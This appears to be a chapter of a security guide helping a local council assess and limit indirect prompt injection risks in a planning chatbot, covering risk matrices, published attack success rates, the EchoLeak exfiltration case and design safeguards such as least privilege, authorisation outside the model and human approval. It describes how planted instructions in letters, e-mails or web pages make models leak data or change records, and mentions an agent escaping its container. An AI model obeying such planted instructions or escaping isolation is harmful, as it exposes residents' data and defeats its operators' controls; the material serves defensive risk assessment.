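The cross-reference table in chapter 6.2 has a row for each risk and a column for each countermeasure. A cross means that the countermeasure reduces the probability of the risk or the extent of the damage, but the table doesn't show which, or by how much. The row for R28 has twelve crosses. The following table applies those twelve countermeasures to the council and adds a judgement on whether each one mainly reduces probability or damage.

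| Countermeasure | Roles | What it could mean for the council | Mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, selecting the model and operator | O, U | Ask suppliers about injection tests and known weaknesses | Likelihood |
| M2, explainability | O, D | Show which passage led to an answer | Damage |
| M8, training on human ratings of outputs | D, U | Ask how the supplier does this | Likelihood |
| M9, robustness | O, D | Ask whether the supplier trains the model on manipulated texts | Likelihood |
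| M11, testing | O, D, U | Put instructions in test letters and watch every tool | Neither by itself |
| M12, checking and formatting inputs | O, D | Remove hidden characters and mark letters as outside text | Likelihood |
| M13, checking outputs | O, D | Block external images and flag unknown links | Damage |
| M15, limiting access to the model | O | Cap the number and cost of requests | Damage |
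| M16, raising awareness | O, D, U | Warn staff and residents that a document can distort an answer | Damage |
| M17, limiting the application's rights | O, U | Remove the status change or have an officer confirm it | Damage |
| M19, logging and monitoring | O, U | Trace each tool call back to the original request | Damage |
| M20, reviewing outputs | U | Have an officer check important messages | Damage |

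The council can't carry out M8 and M9 itself because it can't retrain the hosted model. M15 will probably help less here than against a direct attack, because the author of a malicious letter doesn't need access to the chatbot. It is still useful against injections that try to slow the system down by triggering requests that need a lot of computation.

The table also leaves out how strongly the catalogue recommends each countermeasure, so the team has to read the full entries. Alt and colleagues use "should" when they strongly advise a measure or a comparable one, and "can" when it is optional. They strongly advise operators to restrict an application's rights, but they list detailed logging as optional. The council has good reason to treat logging as necessary, because without it the team may never find out which letter caused a false entry in the case database.

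The catalogue's summary is more helpful than the row for deciding where to start. Alt and colleagues repeat that no method reliably prevents manipulated inputs, and they warn especially about LLMs that read untrustworthy sources. They add that an attack can do very serious damage if such a model can also see confidential data and pass it to outsiders. The planning chatbot reads letters from strangers, has access to personal data and can send e-mail. The council should therefore begin with M17 and ask whether the chatbot needs all three abilities in the same session. If the council only added another filter, a successful injection could still do serious damage.

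A single row can also omit a relevant safeguard. Attackers frequently use indirect injections to extract a chat history, and that extraction falls under R25. The R25 row includes careful handling of sensitive data (M18), but the R28 row does not, even though an attack through a letter can extract less data if the chatbot has access to less. The team should read the rows for an attack's likely consequences as well as the row for the attack itself.

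The row for knowledge poisoning is a weaker guide. It has crosses only for model selection, explainability, robustness and testing. It has none for controlling who can edit documents, which is the obvious safeguard against someone rewriting a planning policy. The catalogue recommends managing access rights, but as part of the ordinary IT security it mentions before the numbered countermeasures. A council that relied on the row alone could test its model thoroughly and still let every employee edit its policies.

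### Gaps to fill

The catalogue says it is not exhaustive and warns of further risks specific to each application. It adds that some risk may remain even if an organisation implements every countermeasure. After working through the 28 risks, the team should therefore go back through its inventory and ask what else could go wrong with each part. It might notice, for example, that the chatbot could send a correct message to the wrong applicant. The team could also compare its list with the OWASP Top 10 or MITRE ATLAS, two threat lists published by other organisations.

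The team will probably find most of the missing threats around the tools, because the catalogue covers tools in less depth than models. Its entry on explainability describes eight families of methods, while its entry on limiting an application's rights is a single paragraph on permissions, trust boundaries and confirmation. The catalogue also doesn't list a browser running code from the model's answer as a separate risk. It mentions this danger only in its advice on checking and reviewing outputs, so a team that reads only the list of risks could miss it.

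Drawings and scanned letters need particular attention because many current models read images as well as text. The catalogue defines an LLM as a model that takes in and produces text, and it marks indirect prompt injection as a text risk. Elsewhere in the chapter on attacks, however, Alt and colleagues describe instructions embedded in images, including some that are hard for a person to see. If the council's model can read site plans, R28 applies to the plans as well as the letters.

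The January 2025 edition also predates the agents that led to new guidance in 2026. It notes that an application may act autonomously on an LLM's output, for example by making unwanted purchases or deleting e-mails. But it has no separate entry for an agent that makes a small mistake early in a long task and builds on it, or for one agent passing a malicious instruction to another. A team building an agent will have to add such threats itself.

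Some judgements in the catalogue are older than its date suggests. Version 2.0 repeats from version 1.1 that there is no evidence of LLMs noticeably increasing malware, and that generative AI can hardly make up for an attacker's lack of expertise. Alt and colleagues wrote this in April 2024, so a team should not rely on it in late 2026 to argue that only skilled attackers matter.

The catalogue doesn't rank its risks by severity. Within each group, they follow the order of the life cycle, so the numbers R1 to R28 don't show how serious each risk is. The crosses don't either. They show how many countermeasures the catalogue connects to each risk, which is two for automation bias and twelve for indirect prompt injection. For the council, a case officer who trusts a wrong summary might cause more harm over a year than an attacker with a hidden instruction. To find out, the team has to estimate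 how often each could happen and how much harm it would do.

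## Estimating how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do

The council has a list of nineteen risks but doesn't know which to treat first. The BSI said in 2023 that the effort an attack takes and the harm it does depend on the particular application, and Alt and colleagues add that the assessment also varies with the users. The same attack could therefore be rated differently for a chatbot used by planning officers and one used by the public. No outside body can rank the risks for the council, so it has to make its own estimates, which published scales and measurements can only narrow down.

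### The BSI's classes and matrix

Under BSI-Standard 200-3, a team places each threat in one of four frequency classes and one of four damage classes. The frequency classes have definite boundaries:

| Frequency | How often the event happens |
|---|---|
| Rare | At most once every five years |
| Medium | Between once every five years and once a year |
| Frequent | Between once a year and once a month |
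| Very frequent | Several times a month |

The damage classes are negligible, limited, considerable and existential, where existential means that the organisation might not survive. The definitions are nearly circular, since the effects of "considerable" damage "can be considerable". The BSI expects each organisation to agree on fuller descriptions with its departments, so that two employees rating the same risk choose the same class. The council might define considerable damage as a resident losing a legal right, or an outsider obtaining the personal data of more than fifty people. The companion standard 200-2 lists kinds of damage to consider, including breaches of law, invasion of privacy, injury, interrupted work, and loss of reputation or money.

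The two classes together give a risk category. The BSI printed a matrix for this purpose, but only to illustrate its examples, and it tells organisations to adapt it. The council could use the following version, which gives the same results as the BSI's worked examples:

| Damage | Rare | Medium | Frequent | Very frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
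| Considerable | Medium | Medium | High | Very high |
| Limited | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Negligible | Low | Low | Low | Low |

A low risk means existing and planned safeguards are sufficient. If the risk is medium, they may not be, and if it is high or very high, they are not. Organisations seldom accept a very high risk.

In the matrix's row for considerable damage, a filter can make successful attacks much rarer without lowering the risk rating. Suppose a malicious letter would succeed about once a year, and a new filter reduces this to once in ten years. The frequency falls from medium to rare, but the risk stays medium. If the council instead removes the chatbot's ability to change a case's status, and the damage falls from considerable to limited, the risk becomes low at either frequency. A tenfold reduction is still worth having, so the coarse matrix exaggerates the difference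 between the two safeguards. The team should know how its matrix behaves before using it to compare safeguards.

### Estimating frequency without a history

The BSI says qualified staff should estimate how often an attack will happen, using statistics and their own experience. It warns that statistics collected for one purpose may not apply to another organisation. There is little data on prompt injection. Incident lists such as OWASP's include only what someone noticed and reported, and a council with a new chatbot has no experience of its own.

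One of the BSI's examples shows how to rate a threat without a record of past attacks. A fictional company records working hours in a web application with a known SQL injection flaw, and no update will come because the manufacturer has gone bankrupt. The BSI rates the threat as frequent because the flaw is public and fairly easy to exploit. It rates the damage as considerable and the risk as high. Prompt injection is also public knowledge, so a team can't call it rare merely because it hasn't happened yet.

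The carmakers' standard ISO/SAE 21434 has a more systematic substitute for missing statistics. According to GRS (2026), a German nuclear safety organisation, the team rates how feasible an attack is, from high if it takes little effort to very low if it takes a great deal. It can do this by considering the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need. The team then combines feasibility with impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5.

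An applicant who wants to plant an instruction in a planning letter needs no special equipment. He can practise on the public chatbot, and after sending the letter he can ask about his own case to make the chatbot read it. Feasibility therefore looks high. Many easy attacks are never tried, so to estimate how often this one will happen, the council also has to consider motive, and a planning permit can be worth a lot of money.

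In EBIOS Risk Manager, ANSSI's example of a suitable method, participants rate the severity of a feared event, such as a false entry in the case database, and then rate the likelihood of each route to it. An applicant's letter and a stolen staff password might both lead to the false entry, so the two routes share a severity rating. The team estimates the likelihood of each route step by step, and has to write down what the attacker does first, what must happen next and which step would be hardest.

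Writing out a scenario takes longer than choosing two classes for each entry on a list, but the result is easier to check. A colleague who thinks that no officer would ever open the letter in the chatbot can point to that step, which is easier than arguing with a class of "medium". The council could use the BSI's classes for all nineteen risks and write out scenarios only for the few with the worst damage.

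### The three conditions for serious damage

Damage is usually easier to estimate than frequency, because it depends mostly on what the organisation has connected to the application. The BSI considers it especially dangerous when an application reads content from insecure sources, has access to sensitive information, and has a channel through which that information can leak. An attacker can then place an instruction in the content that makes the application leak the information. If any of the three conditions is missing, such an indirect injection can't steal data, though it may still do other harm.

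Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, described nearly the same combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). His three elements are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He was writing for people who connect tools to an assistant themselves. Each tool may look harmless by itself, so the user may give the assistant all three elements without noticing.

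Meta turned the idea into a design rule in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties unless a person supervises it:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a database record, so Meta's third property is broader than Willison's or the BSI's. Suppose the council's chatbot can't send e-mail, fetch images or otherwise pass data to outsiders, but can still mark a case as approved. The chatbot would pass a test for leaks, but it would still have all three properties under Meta's rule, and the council would have to remove one or have an officer approve the change.

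Willison pointed out that Meta's rule also has a gap, because an agent with only the first and third properties can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads strangers' messages and can post on the council's public website can publish something false without access to private data. An injection can also make a chatbot give residents a wrong deadline even if the chatbot has only the first property. The three conditions are therefore a test for the worst outcomes, and a team that finds only two of them should still go through the damage classes.

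Teams are most likely to miss the third condition, since data can leak without a tool designed for sending it. Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, built an agent that could search a company's knowledge base and fetch web pages but had no e-mail tool. The address of a web page can carry a secret to an attacker's server, just as the address of an image can. A tool listed in an inventory as "reads websites" can therefore also send data out.

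If all three conditions hold, the council should rate the damage from an indirect injection as at least considerable, unless the data at risk are trivial. As with the need for protection, the most sensitive document the chatbot can access determines the rating.

### Measured success rates

Several groups have measured how often injections work. Their results differ greatly because they tested different things, and none of the groups measured how often anyone will attack the council.

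Rall and colleagues hid instructions in a web page and asked their agent to summarise it. An attack succeeded if a secret from the knowledge base reached the researchers' server. They tried many variants of the instructions, each of them once per model, with no protection beyond what the model itself had. Some of their results were:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Size in parameters |
|---|---|---|
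| Grok 4 | 72.4% | Not given |
| Mercury | 29.1% | Not given |
| Qwen3 235B | 28.3% | 235 billion |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.8% | 109 billion |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.1% | 402 billion |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.2% | 32.8 billion |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% | Not given |

The choice of model alone changed the attack's success rate by a factor of twelve. Model size did not reliably predict resistance, as the larger Llama resisted better than the smaller one but the larger Qwen did much worse than its smaller version. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model recognised the attack, because the attack needed several steps in a row and a weak model may fail at one of them. The researchers sent their agent straight to the malicious page, whereas a real attacker would first have to get the agent to visit it. But they tried each variant only once, and they note that an attacker who repeats an attack may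 do better.

Public competitions test agents against attacks from many people who are trying hard. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on one in which participants attacked 22 agents in 44 scenarios. They submitted 1.8 million prompt injections, of which more than 60,000, or a little over 3 per cent, caused an agent to violate its rules. The submissions include beginners' first tries as well as attacks by people who had found something that worked, so this percentage does not measure the risk. When the organisers ran selected attacks against 19 models, nearly all broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

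Published defences have done poorly against attackers who know about them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce forbidden content. Attacks they adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve. The inventors of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. A supplier's figure from a fixed set of known attacks may therefore be accurate but of little use for estimating how often an attacker who adapts would succeed.

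Developers also publish attack success rates in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) includes results from a benchmark of strong attacks that the security company Gray Swan developed and ran. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. The attacker succeeded at least once in 33.6 per cent of cases with ten attempts, and in 63 per cent with a hundred. These figures apply to one version of one model, so the council should look for the same three figures for the model it is buying.

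To get from a success rate to a frequency class, the team needs to multiply several estimates:

successful attacks per year = malicious letters per year × share the chatbot reads × share it obeys × share the application fails to stop

Suppose twenty applicants a year attempt an attack, the chatbot reads half of their letters and the application blocks none of the attacks. With Claude 3 Haiku, for which Rall and colleagues measured a success rate of 6 per cent, the council would expect 0.6 successful attacks a year, which counts as a medium frequency. With Grok 4, at 72.4 per cent, it would expect about seven, which counts as frequent. If the damage were considerable, this would raise the risk from medium to high. The figure of twenty is a guess, though, and a different guess could change the frequency class as easily as a different model could.

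### Many attempts

Attackers can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker has about a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts, and a 63 per cent chance in 100. So somebody may eventually break into an application even if its supplier advertises that the model resists 99 per cent of injections.

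The formula assumes that p stays the same and that attempts are independent, but neither is usually true. If an injection always works against one application in a hundred and never against the others, the average success rate is 1 per cent. The chance that at least one of 500 attempts against a randomly chosen application succeeds is also only 1 per cent, because repetition doesn't help where the attack can't work. Real applications are somewhere between this case and the one the formula assumes.

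For Claude Opus 4.5, for example, the attack success rate was 4.7 per cent for one attempt. From that figure, the formula predicts 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for a hundred, but Gray Swan measured 33.6 per cent and 63 per cent. This is probably because some test scenarios were much harder than others, so the later attempts were mostly failures in the hard ones. The formula overstated the risk in this case, although 63 per cent is still high.

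The calculation can also understate the likelihood of a successful attack. An attacker who sees the chatbot's answers learns from each failure and improves the next attempt, so p rises. It also jumps for every attacker if someone publishes an injection that works. The likelihood may instead fall because the supplier updates the model or a member of staff notices forty strange letters from the same address. A limit on the number of requests helps mainly by reducing n, but it doesn't restrict attempts the attacker makes on his own copy of the model.

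For a council's rating, n is the number of attempts on its own chatbot. An attacker who writes once to each of 500 councils will probably succeed somewhere, but each council faces only one of those attempts. A supplier that serves all 500 councils should use the total across them.

### EchoLeak as a check on the ratings

A real case can show whether a rating method would have given warning in time. In June 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, disclosed a flaw it called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a worker's e-mail, files and chats. An attacker could send the worker an e-mail containing instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that e-mail to answer a question from the worker, the instructions could make it leak confidential information through the address of an image, a route the BSI had warned about in 2023. The worker didn't have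 to click on anything or even open the e-mail.

Microsoft had several protections against this kind of attack, and the researchers bypassed each one. The company classed the flaw as critical, fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

A team rating Copilot a month before the disclosure would have found no known incidents and a large supplier with several layers of protection, so it might well have called the attack rare. In the matrix, a rare attack with considerable damage is a medium risk. That rating isn't absurd, given that nobody is known to have lost data, but it depended on the method remaining undiscovered. It took specialists to find EchoLeak, but an attacker who knew the method would only have had to send an e-mail. If somebody had published the method before Microsoft fixed the flaw, the frequency could have gone from rare to frequent in a day, and customers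 could not have repaired the product themselves.

The three-condition test would have done better, because it needs no estimate of frequency. Copilot read messages from strangers, had access to confidential files and could load an image from an address that contained data. A team could have established the first two conditions from the product's description. The third was harder to see because Microsoft had restricted where images could come from, and a careful team might have concluded that Copilot could not send data out. It is safer to assume that an application can send data out unless it has no means of contacting outsiders, and that a filter reduces the frequency of attacks but not the damage each one does.

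EchoLeak shows that the whole chain can work in a widely used product from a supplier with far more security staff than a council has. The council can't use it to estimate how often such attacks happen, because it is a single flaw found by researchers who were looking for it.

### False precision and the need to rank

Multiplying a guessed number of attackers by a success rate from somebody else's test of a different model produces a figure that looks scientific but isn't. The BSI had already noted in Standard 100-3, the predecessor of 200-3, that assessing probability is "often difficult in practice". In 200-3 it prefers classes to figures, because a quantitative analysis needs extensive data that organisations mostly don't have. It advises no more than five classes on each scale and says that most users end up with only two in practice, such as limited and considerable.

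Some damage is also hard to price. ULD's *Datenschutz und Technik I/II* (2026), lecture slides from the data protection authority of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, gives the examples of a human life and the loss of the right to vote. A planning objection that a resident never got to make is a smaller example. The slides also warn that multiplying probability by damage can hide a catastrophe, because a tiny probability makes even an enormous loss look small. ULD suggests adding a limit that applies regardless of probability, such as a maximum of one million euros for any single loss.

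Classes don't remove that second problem. In the council's matrix, a rare event with existential damage gets the same rating as one with considerable damage. The council could adopt its own version of ULD's limit, for example that no letter may expose more than one applicant's file, however unlikely the attack.

Organisations can also skip the ratings. Switzerland's NCSC's *Cybersicherheits- und Resilienzmethode* (2025) replaces a full risk analysis with an extended set of baseline requirements. For ordinary systems, this may well be the better use of a small team's time. A team can also apply Meta's Rule of Two without estimating anything. But the baseline for LLM applications is still changing, and even a team with good rules has to decide what to do first and whether a useful feature justifies an exception.

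The objection is stronger against precise figures than against rankings. The council has to decide whether to spend the next month on malicious letters or on invented deadlines, and it can do that without knowing whether a malicious letter will succeed 0.6 or 0.8 times a year. If it refuses to estimate, somebody will still have to choose, and will probably pick whichever risk was in the news.

A sensible compromise is to use classes, write down the reason for each, and then see what happens if the frequency is one class too low. With invented but plausible estimates, part of the council's list might look like this:

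| Risk | Frequency | Damage | Risk category | Category if the event is one class more frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R4, the chatbot invents a deadline | Frequent | Considerable | High | Very high |
| R8, an officer copies a wrong summary into a decision | Frequent | Limited | Medium | High |
| R28, a letter makes the chatbot change a case's status | Medium | Considerable | Medium | High |
| R25, a resident obtains another applicant's file | Rare | Considerable | Medium | Medium |
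| R14, someone has the chatbot write malware | Rare | Negligible | Low | Low |

On these estimates, the worst risk involves no attacker, and it stays at the top even if the others are more frequent than the council thinks. R14 can wait under either assumption, so debating it further would waste time. The estimate matters for R28, because raising it by one class would make the risk high. The council could test its own chatbot with sample letters that contain harmless instructions. This would help it estimate the share of such letters whose instructions the chatbot follows, but not how many applicants will try an attack. The United Kingdom's NCSC argued in December 2025 that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, so the team shouldn't enter zero for that share even if the chatbot follows none of the test instructions.

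## Limiting what the application can reach and do

The NCSC's blog post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025, argues that developers should expect some injections to succeed. David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, wrote it after noticing that many security professionals who knew web applications assumed prompt injection was like SQL injection. A team that assumes this may expect a complete fix like the one for databases, and give its chatbot too much access in the meantime.

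### Why the database remedy doesn't work for LLMs

Suppose the council's website has an old form where residents look up a case. The program puts whatever the resident types between the quotation marks of a database command:

`SELECT status FROM cases WHERE number = '...'`

If a resident types `x' OR '1'='1`, the first quotation mark closes the value early and the rest adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns the status of every case. To prevent this, programmers use a parameterised query, which sends a command containing a placeholder and sends the resident's text separately. The database treats the text purely as a value, whatever it contains, so it looks for a case whose number is literally `x' OR '1'='1` and finds none.

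An LLM has no such placeholder. It predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from all the tokens so far, whether they came from the council's instructions or an architect's letter. Developers can mark the letter as data, train the model to prefer the council's instructions or try to detect attacks, but David C points out that all these methods try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks. He concludes that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection as completely as they can stop SQL injection.

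He suggests treating the LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead. A confused deputy is a program that has more rights than the person making a request and can be tricked into using them on that person's behalf. Norm Hardy described the best-known example in 1988. A compiler, which translates programs into machine code, had permission to write in a system directory that also contained a billing file. Customers could name a file to receive some of the compiler's output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler overwrote it and destroyed the data, although the customer had no right to change that file.

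Programmers can fix an ordinary "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its own permissions. A compiler, for example, can track which file name came from the customer and check whether the customer may write to that file. But an LLM that has processed a resident's question, three policies and an architect's letter can't reliably identify which of them led it to request a change of status.

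### The NCSC's four steps

David C recommends four steps, which he aligns with ETSI's TS 104 223:

1. **Awareness.** Developers need to know that this kind of attack exists. Security staff and whoever owns the risk need to know that no product will remove it completely.
2. **Secure design.** The team should assume that an attacker can use any tool the LLM can call, and restrict the tools with safeguards that don't depend on an LLM.
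3. **Making attacks harder.** Marking outside text as data can make it less likely that the model obeys an injection, but lists of forbidden phrases are easy to get around.
4. **Monitoring.** The team should log enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including all inputs, outputs and tool calls. An attacker will probably need several tries, so failed tool calls may be an early sign.

He says the most important step in design is understanding that an LLM is inherently confusable. For tools, he has in mind deterministic safeguards, in which ordinary program code applies a fixed rule, such as refusing every change of status that a resident requests. By contrast, Brauchler (2025), in the Black Hat security conference talk *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, described filters that judge whether text looks malicious as statistical measures that offer no hard guarantees.

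The council can also use David C's worst case to test each tool. If the council wouldn't give an anonymous applicant a login that could change any case's status, it shouldn't give that ability to a chatbot that reads the applicant's letters.

David C writes that an LLM may not be suitable for a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk. An application that reads applicants' letters and grants planning permits by itself is probably such a system. The council can still use the chatbot to explain planning rules and leave the permits to its officers.

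He fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. Many websites adopted databases without protecting them, attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults spread only after a decade of break-ins. His comparison is more a warning than a forecast, but LLM developers are arguably in a worse position than web developers were, because they have no equivalent of the parameterised query.

### The six zero-trust principles

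The BSI and ANSSI had published design advice with a similar premise a few months earlier, in *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*. The paper first appeared in August 2025 (on 11 August, according to ANSSI's list *Jointly led international publications*), although ANSSI's page for it is dated 12 May 2026.

Programs inside an office network often accept one another's requests by default. Under zero trust, the council's case database would check every request from the chatbot as if it came from outside. It would check which resident is logged in, whether the session is still valid, whether the case belongs to that resident and whether residents are allowed to do what the chatbot is requesting. According to Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025), the French and German agencies warn against blindly trusting the outputs and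 automated actions of an LLM system that an attacker may have compromised. In the slides *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* (2025), BSI official Kühn also advises against fully autonomous operation without human oversight.

A summary of the paper in a policy database, Universidad de los Andes' *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, lists six principles and notes that the agencies don't prescribe specific technologies. Each organisation therefore has to decide what the principles mean for its own application. For the planning chatbot, they could mean the following:

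| Principle | Risk at the council | Possible measure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | The chatbot opens another applicant's file | Check the user's identity and rights at each request | A search covers only the logged-in resident's cases |
| Input and output restrictions | A letter brings in an instruction, or an answer carries private data out | Limit what can enter the prompt and what the model can pass on | The status tool accepts only a case number and one of five values |
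| Sandboxing | An injection in one session affects other sessions or systems | Separate sessions and restrict network access | The application deletes a letter's text from the chatbot's memory when the session ends |
| Monitoring, reporting and controlling | An attacker practises for weeks without anyone noticing | Log tool calls and give someone the means to stop them | Ten refused calls in an hour switch off the e-mail tool |
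| Threat intelligence | A newly published attack makes the old frequency estimate too low | Follow reports of attacks and test the relevant ones | A developer tries a new injection on a test copy |
| Awareness | A case officer trusts a manipulated summary | Train staff to recognise the limits of the system | The officer reads the original letter before deciding |

Identity checks give less protection here than in an ordinary network. When an attacker's letter makes the council's chatbot request a change of status, the request can pass every identity check because it does come from that chatbot, in a real user's session. Zero trust limits how many cases the attacker can reach through that session, but it doesn't reveal who caused the request. Privacy Daily reports that the BSI and ANSSI acknowledge that some risk may remain even if an organisation follows all six principles.

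Threat intelligence and awareness give the weakest protection by themselves, since someone has to act on the information in time. They are still worth the effort, because a team that misses news of a flaw like EchoLeak will keep an outdated risk rating.

The principles leave the council with several practical choices, and each has a cost.

### Removing a source or a tool

The most reliable choice is to remove something the attack needs, because that protection doesn't depend on how the model behaves. If the chatbot can't read letters, an instruction hidden in a letter can't affect it, and if it has no tool for changing a status, no instruction can make it change one.

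The council loses a feature each time, but it can often keep most of the benefit by splitting the application. One chatbot could serve residents, with access to the planning policies and the status of their own cases but not to letters. Another could summarise letters for case officers, with no access to e-mail, the web or the tool that changes a status. An applicant could still plant an instruction in a letter to distort its summary, but this second chatbot couldn't alter a record or send the file to anyone.

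This safeguard can fail if the team overlooks a route, such as an image address that carries data out. It can also fail if officers find the restricted chatbot too limited and paste letters into a public one, where the council has no control over the data. Before removing a feature, the team should find out who relies on it and offer them another way to do the work. Officers would also undo the separation between the two chatbots if they saved summaries of letters in the policy folder.

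### Whose rights the chatbot uses

Developers often give an application one account that can read everything its users might need. The planning chatbot could then read every case, and only its instructions would stop it from showing one applicant's file to another. That makes it the kind of deputy Hardy described. Under least privilege, it should have only the access its task requires, which for a resident's question is generally access to that resident's own cases.

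The chatbot can act with the resident's own rights only if it can identify the resident, so the council has to require a login for anything beyond public information. The search software also has to store the access rights for each passage along with its text. This can take a lot of work if the existing files have no consistent access rights.

This limit helps less when an officer uses the chatbot, because officers can open every case in their area. McKerchar explains in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article from the security company Sophos, that the agent carries out the planted instructions with the user's privileges and the user never sees the attack. An applicant who plants instructions in a letter could therefore use the officer's access to reach files the applicant is not entitled to open.

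David C quotes a stricter rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When an LLM processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. For a session with several authors, the rule could be written as:

rights in the session = rights of the user that every author of text in the prompt also has

Suppose an officer may read all cases and change their status, while an applicant may only read his own case. Once the chatbot has read the applicant's letter, it may read that one case and change nothing. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* likewise argues that the functions available to a model should change with the kind of data it receives.

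The rule can quickly make a chatbot less useful. If the officer adds an objection from a neighbour, who is allowed to see only the public part of the file, the chatbot loses access to the rest of the file. The officer would then have to start a new session for each author or compare the letters without the chatbot. The rule also depends on correct labels. If someone misfiled a letter as a council document, the chatbot would keep privileges it should have lost.

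### Checking authorisation outside the model

A developer might write in the chatbot's instructions, "Only change a case's status if the user is a case officer." This leaves the decision to the LLM, which an attacker would be trying to influence. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, advises against this. According to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance* (2024), the alliance wants authorisation to be decided and enforced outside the LLM in every case.

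At the council, the LLM would only propose a change. Ordinary code would receive the case number and the new status, look up the user's role in the staff directory, check that the case is in the officer's area and confirm that the procedure allows the change. For example, it could refuse to move a case from "received" straight to "approved". An injection can't override these checks, because the code doesn't interpret the letter.

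Somebody has to write these rules and update them as the planning procedure changes. If they are too strict, officers will ask for exceptions, and each exception lets an attacker do more. The check also can't detect every attack. An officer may be allowed to close case 2417, and a letter may make the chatbot propose closing it while the officer is asking about something else. The user, the case and the action are all valid, so the code allows the change. To stop it, the application would need to track where the proposal came from, or a person would have to check it.

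### Sandboxes and reversible actions

A sandbox is most useful where the application runs code or opens complicated files. The council could convert applicants' PDFs to text in an isolated environment that has no network connection and is deleted after each file. If a malicious PDF takes over the converter, the attacker can reach only the file he sent. The main drawback is the work of setting up and maintaining the environment, though it also adds some delay for each document.

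Isolation can fail, as it did when the agent in the BSI's 2023 warning broke out of its container. Isolation that works as designed can still fail to stop an attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits SMTP, the protocol for sending e-mail. An injected prompt can then make the program send out sensitive data in a plausible message, because the sandbox restricts which services the program can contact but doesn't check whether a particular message is legitimate. If the chatbot needs to send e-mail, the council needs a further check on recipients and content.

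Making actions reversible reduces the damage when other safeguards fail. The case database can keep every earlier status, and the e-mail tool can save drafts or hold messages for half an hour before sending. In their joint guidance on agents, CISA and its partners advise organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*.

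The delay makes applicants wait longer for an answer, and an undo function helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. Some effects also can't be reversed. The council can restore a status in seconds, but an applicant who saw "approved" may already have demolished a wall. Nor can the council undo the disclosure of personal data to an outsider. The team should therefore ask whether both the database entry and the consequences of an action can be reversed.

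### Human approval

Both the BSI and ANSSI advise relying on people for critical decisions. An officer who confirms each change of status can catch attacks and ordinary mistakes, and can also consider circumstances the rules don't cover.

Approval takes time, though, and becomes less effective the more often people have to give it. If the chatbot proposes 200 changes a week and each takes two minutes to check, the council spends nearly seven hours a week on approvals. A single malicious proposal in a year would be hidden among more than ten thousand harmless ones, and an officer who has confirmed thousands of correct proposals will probably not read the next one carefully. It would be better to require approval only where the damage could be considerable and let fixed rules handle the rest.

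The BSI warned in 2023 that a manipulated chatbot may argue convincingly for a malicious action, so the design of the approval screen is important. Suppose a letter contains instructions for the chatbot to approve the case and say that the head of planning has already agreed. If the officer sees only the chatbot's summary and a button, they will base their decision on evidence the attacker wrote. The screen should take its information directly from the database. It should show the case number, the old status and the proposed one, name the documents the chatbot read in the session, and link to the originals. The chatbot's explanation can appear separately, with a label warning that an applicant's text may have influenced it.

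The approver also needs the knowledge and authority to refuse. A resident can confirm that an e-mail address is correct but can't judge whether a planning case meets the conditions for approval. An officer whose manager counts approvals per hour will have a reason not to open the original letters.

### Designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions

The council mostly cares about what happens after the model obeys a planted instruction, and a developer can rule out some of those consequences without making the model any more resistant. Experts often say that prompt injection has no fix, which is hard to dispute as a statement about the models themselves. *Agentic AI and Security* quotes the security specialist Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." In the guide covered by The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines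 to protect LLMs from persistent threats*, the BSI wrote that no "single bullet proof solution" exists at present.

The best-known attempt is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). David C cites it as one of the first major publications on reducing the risk through design. It uses two LLMs, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. Suppose an officer types, "Find out which documents are missing from case 2417 and e-mail the list to the architect." CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

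1. The planning LLM receives only the officer's request. It writes a short program that opens the file, lists the missing documents, looks up the architect's address in the case database and sends her the list.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
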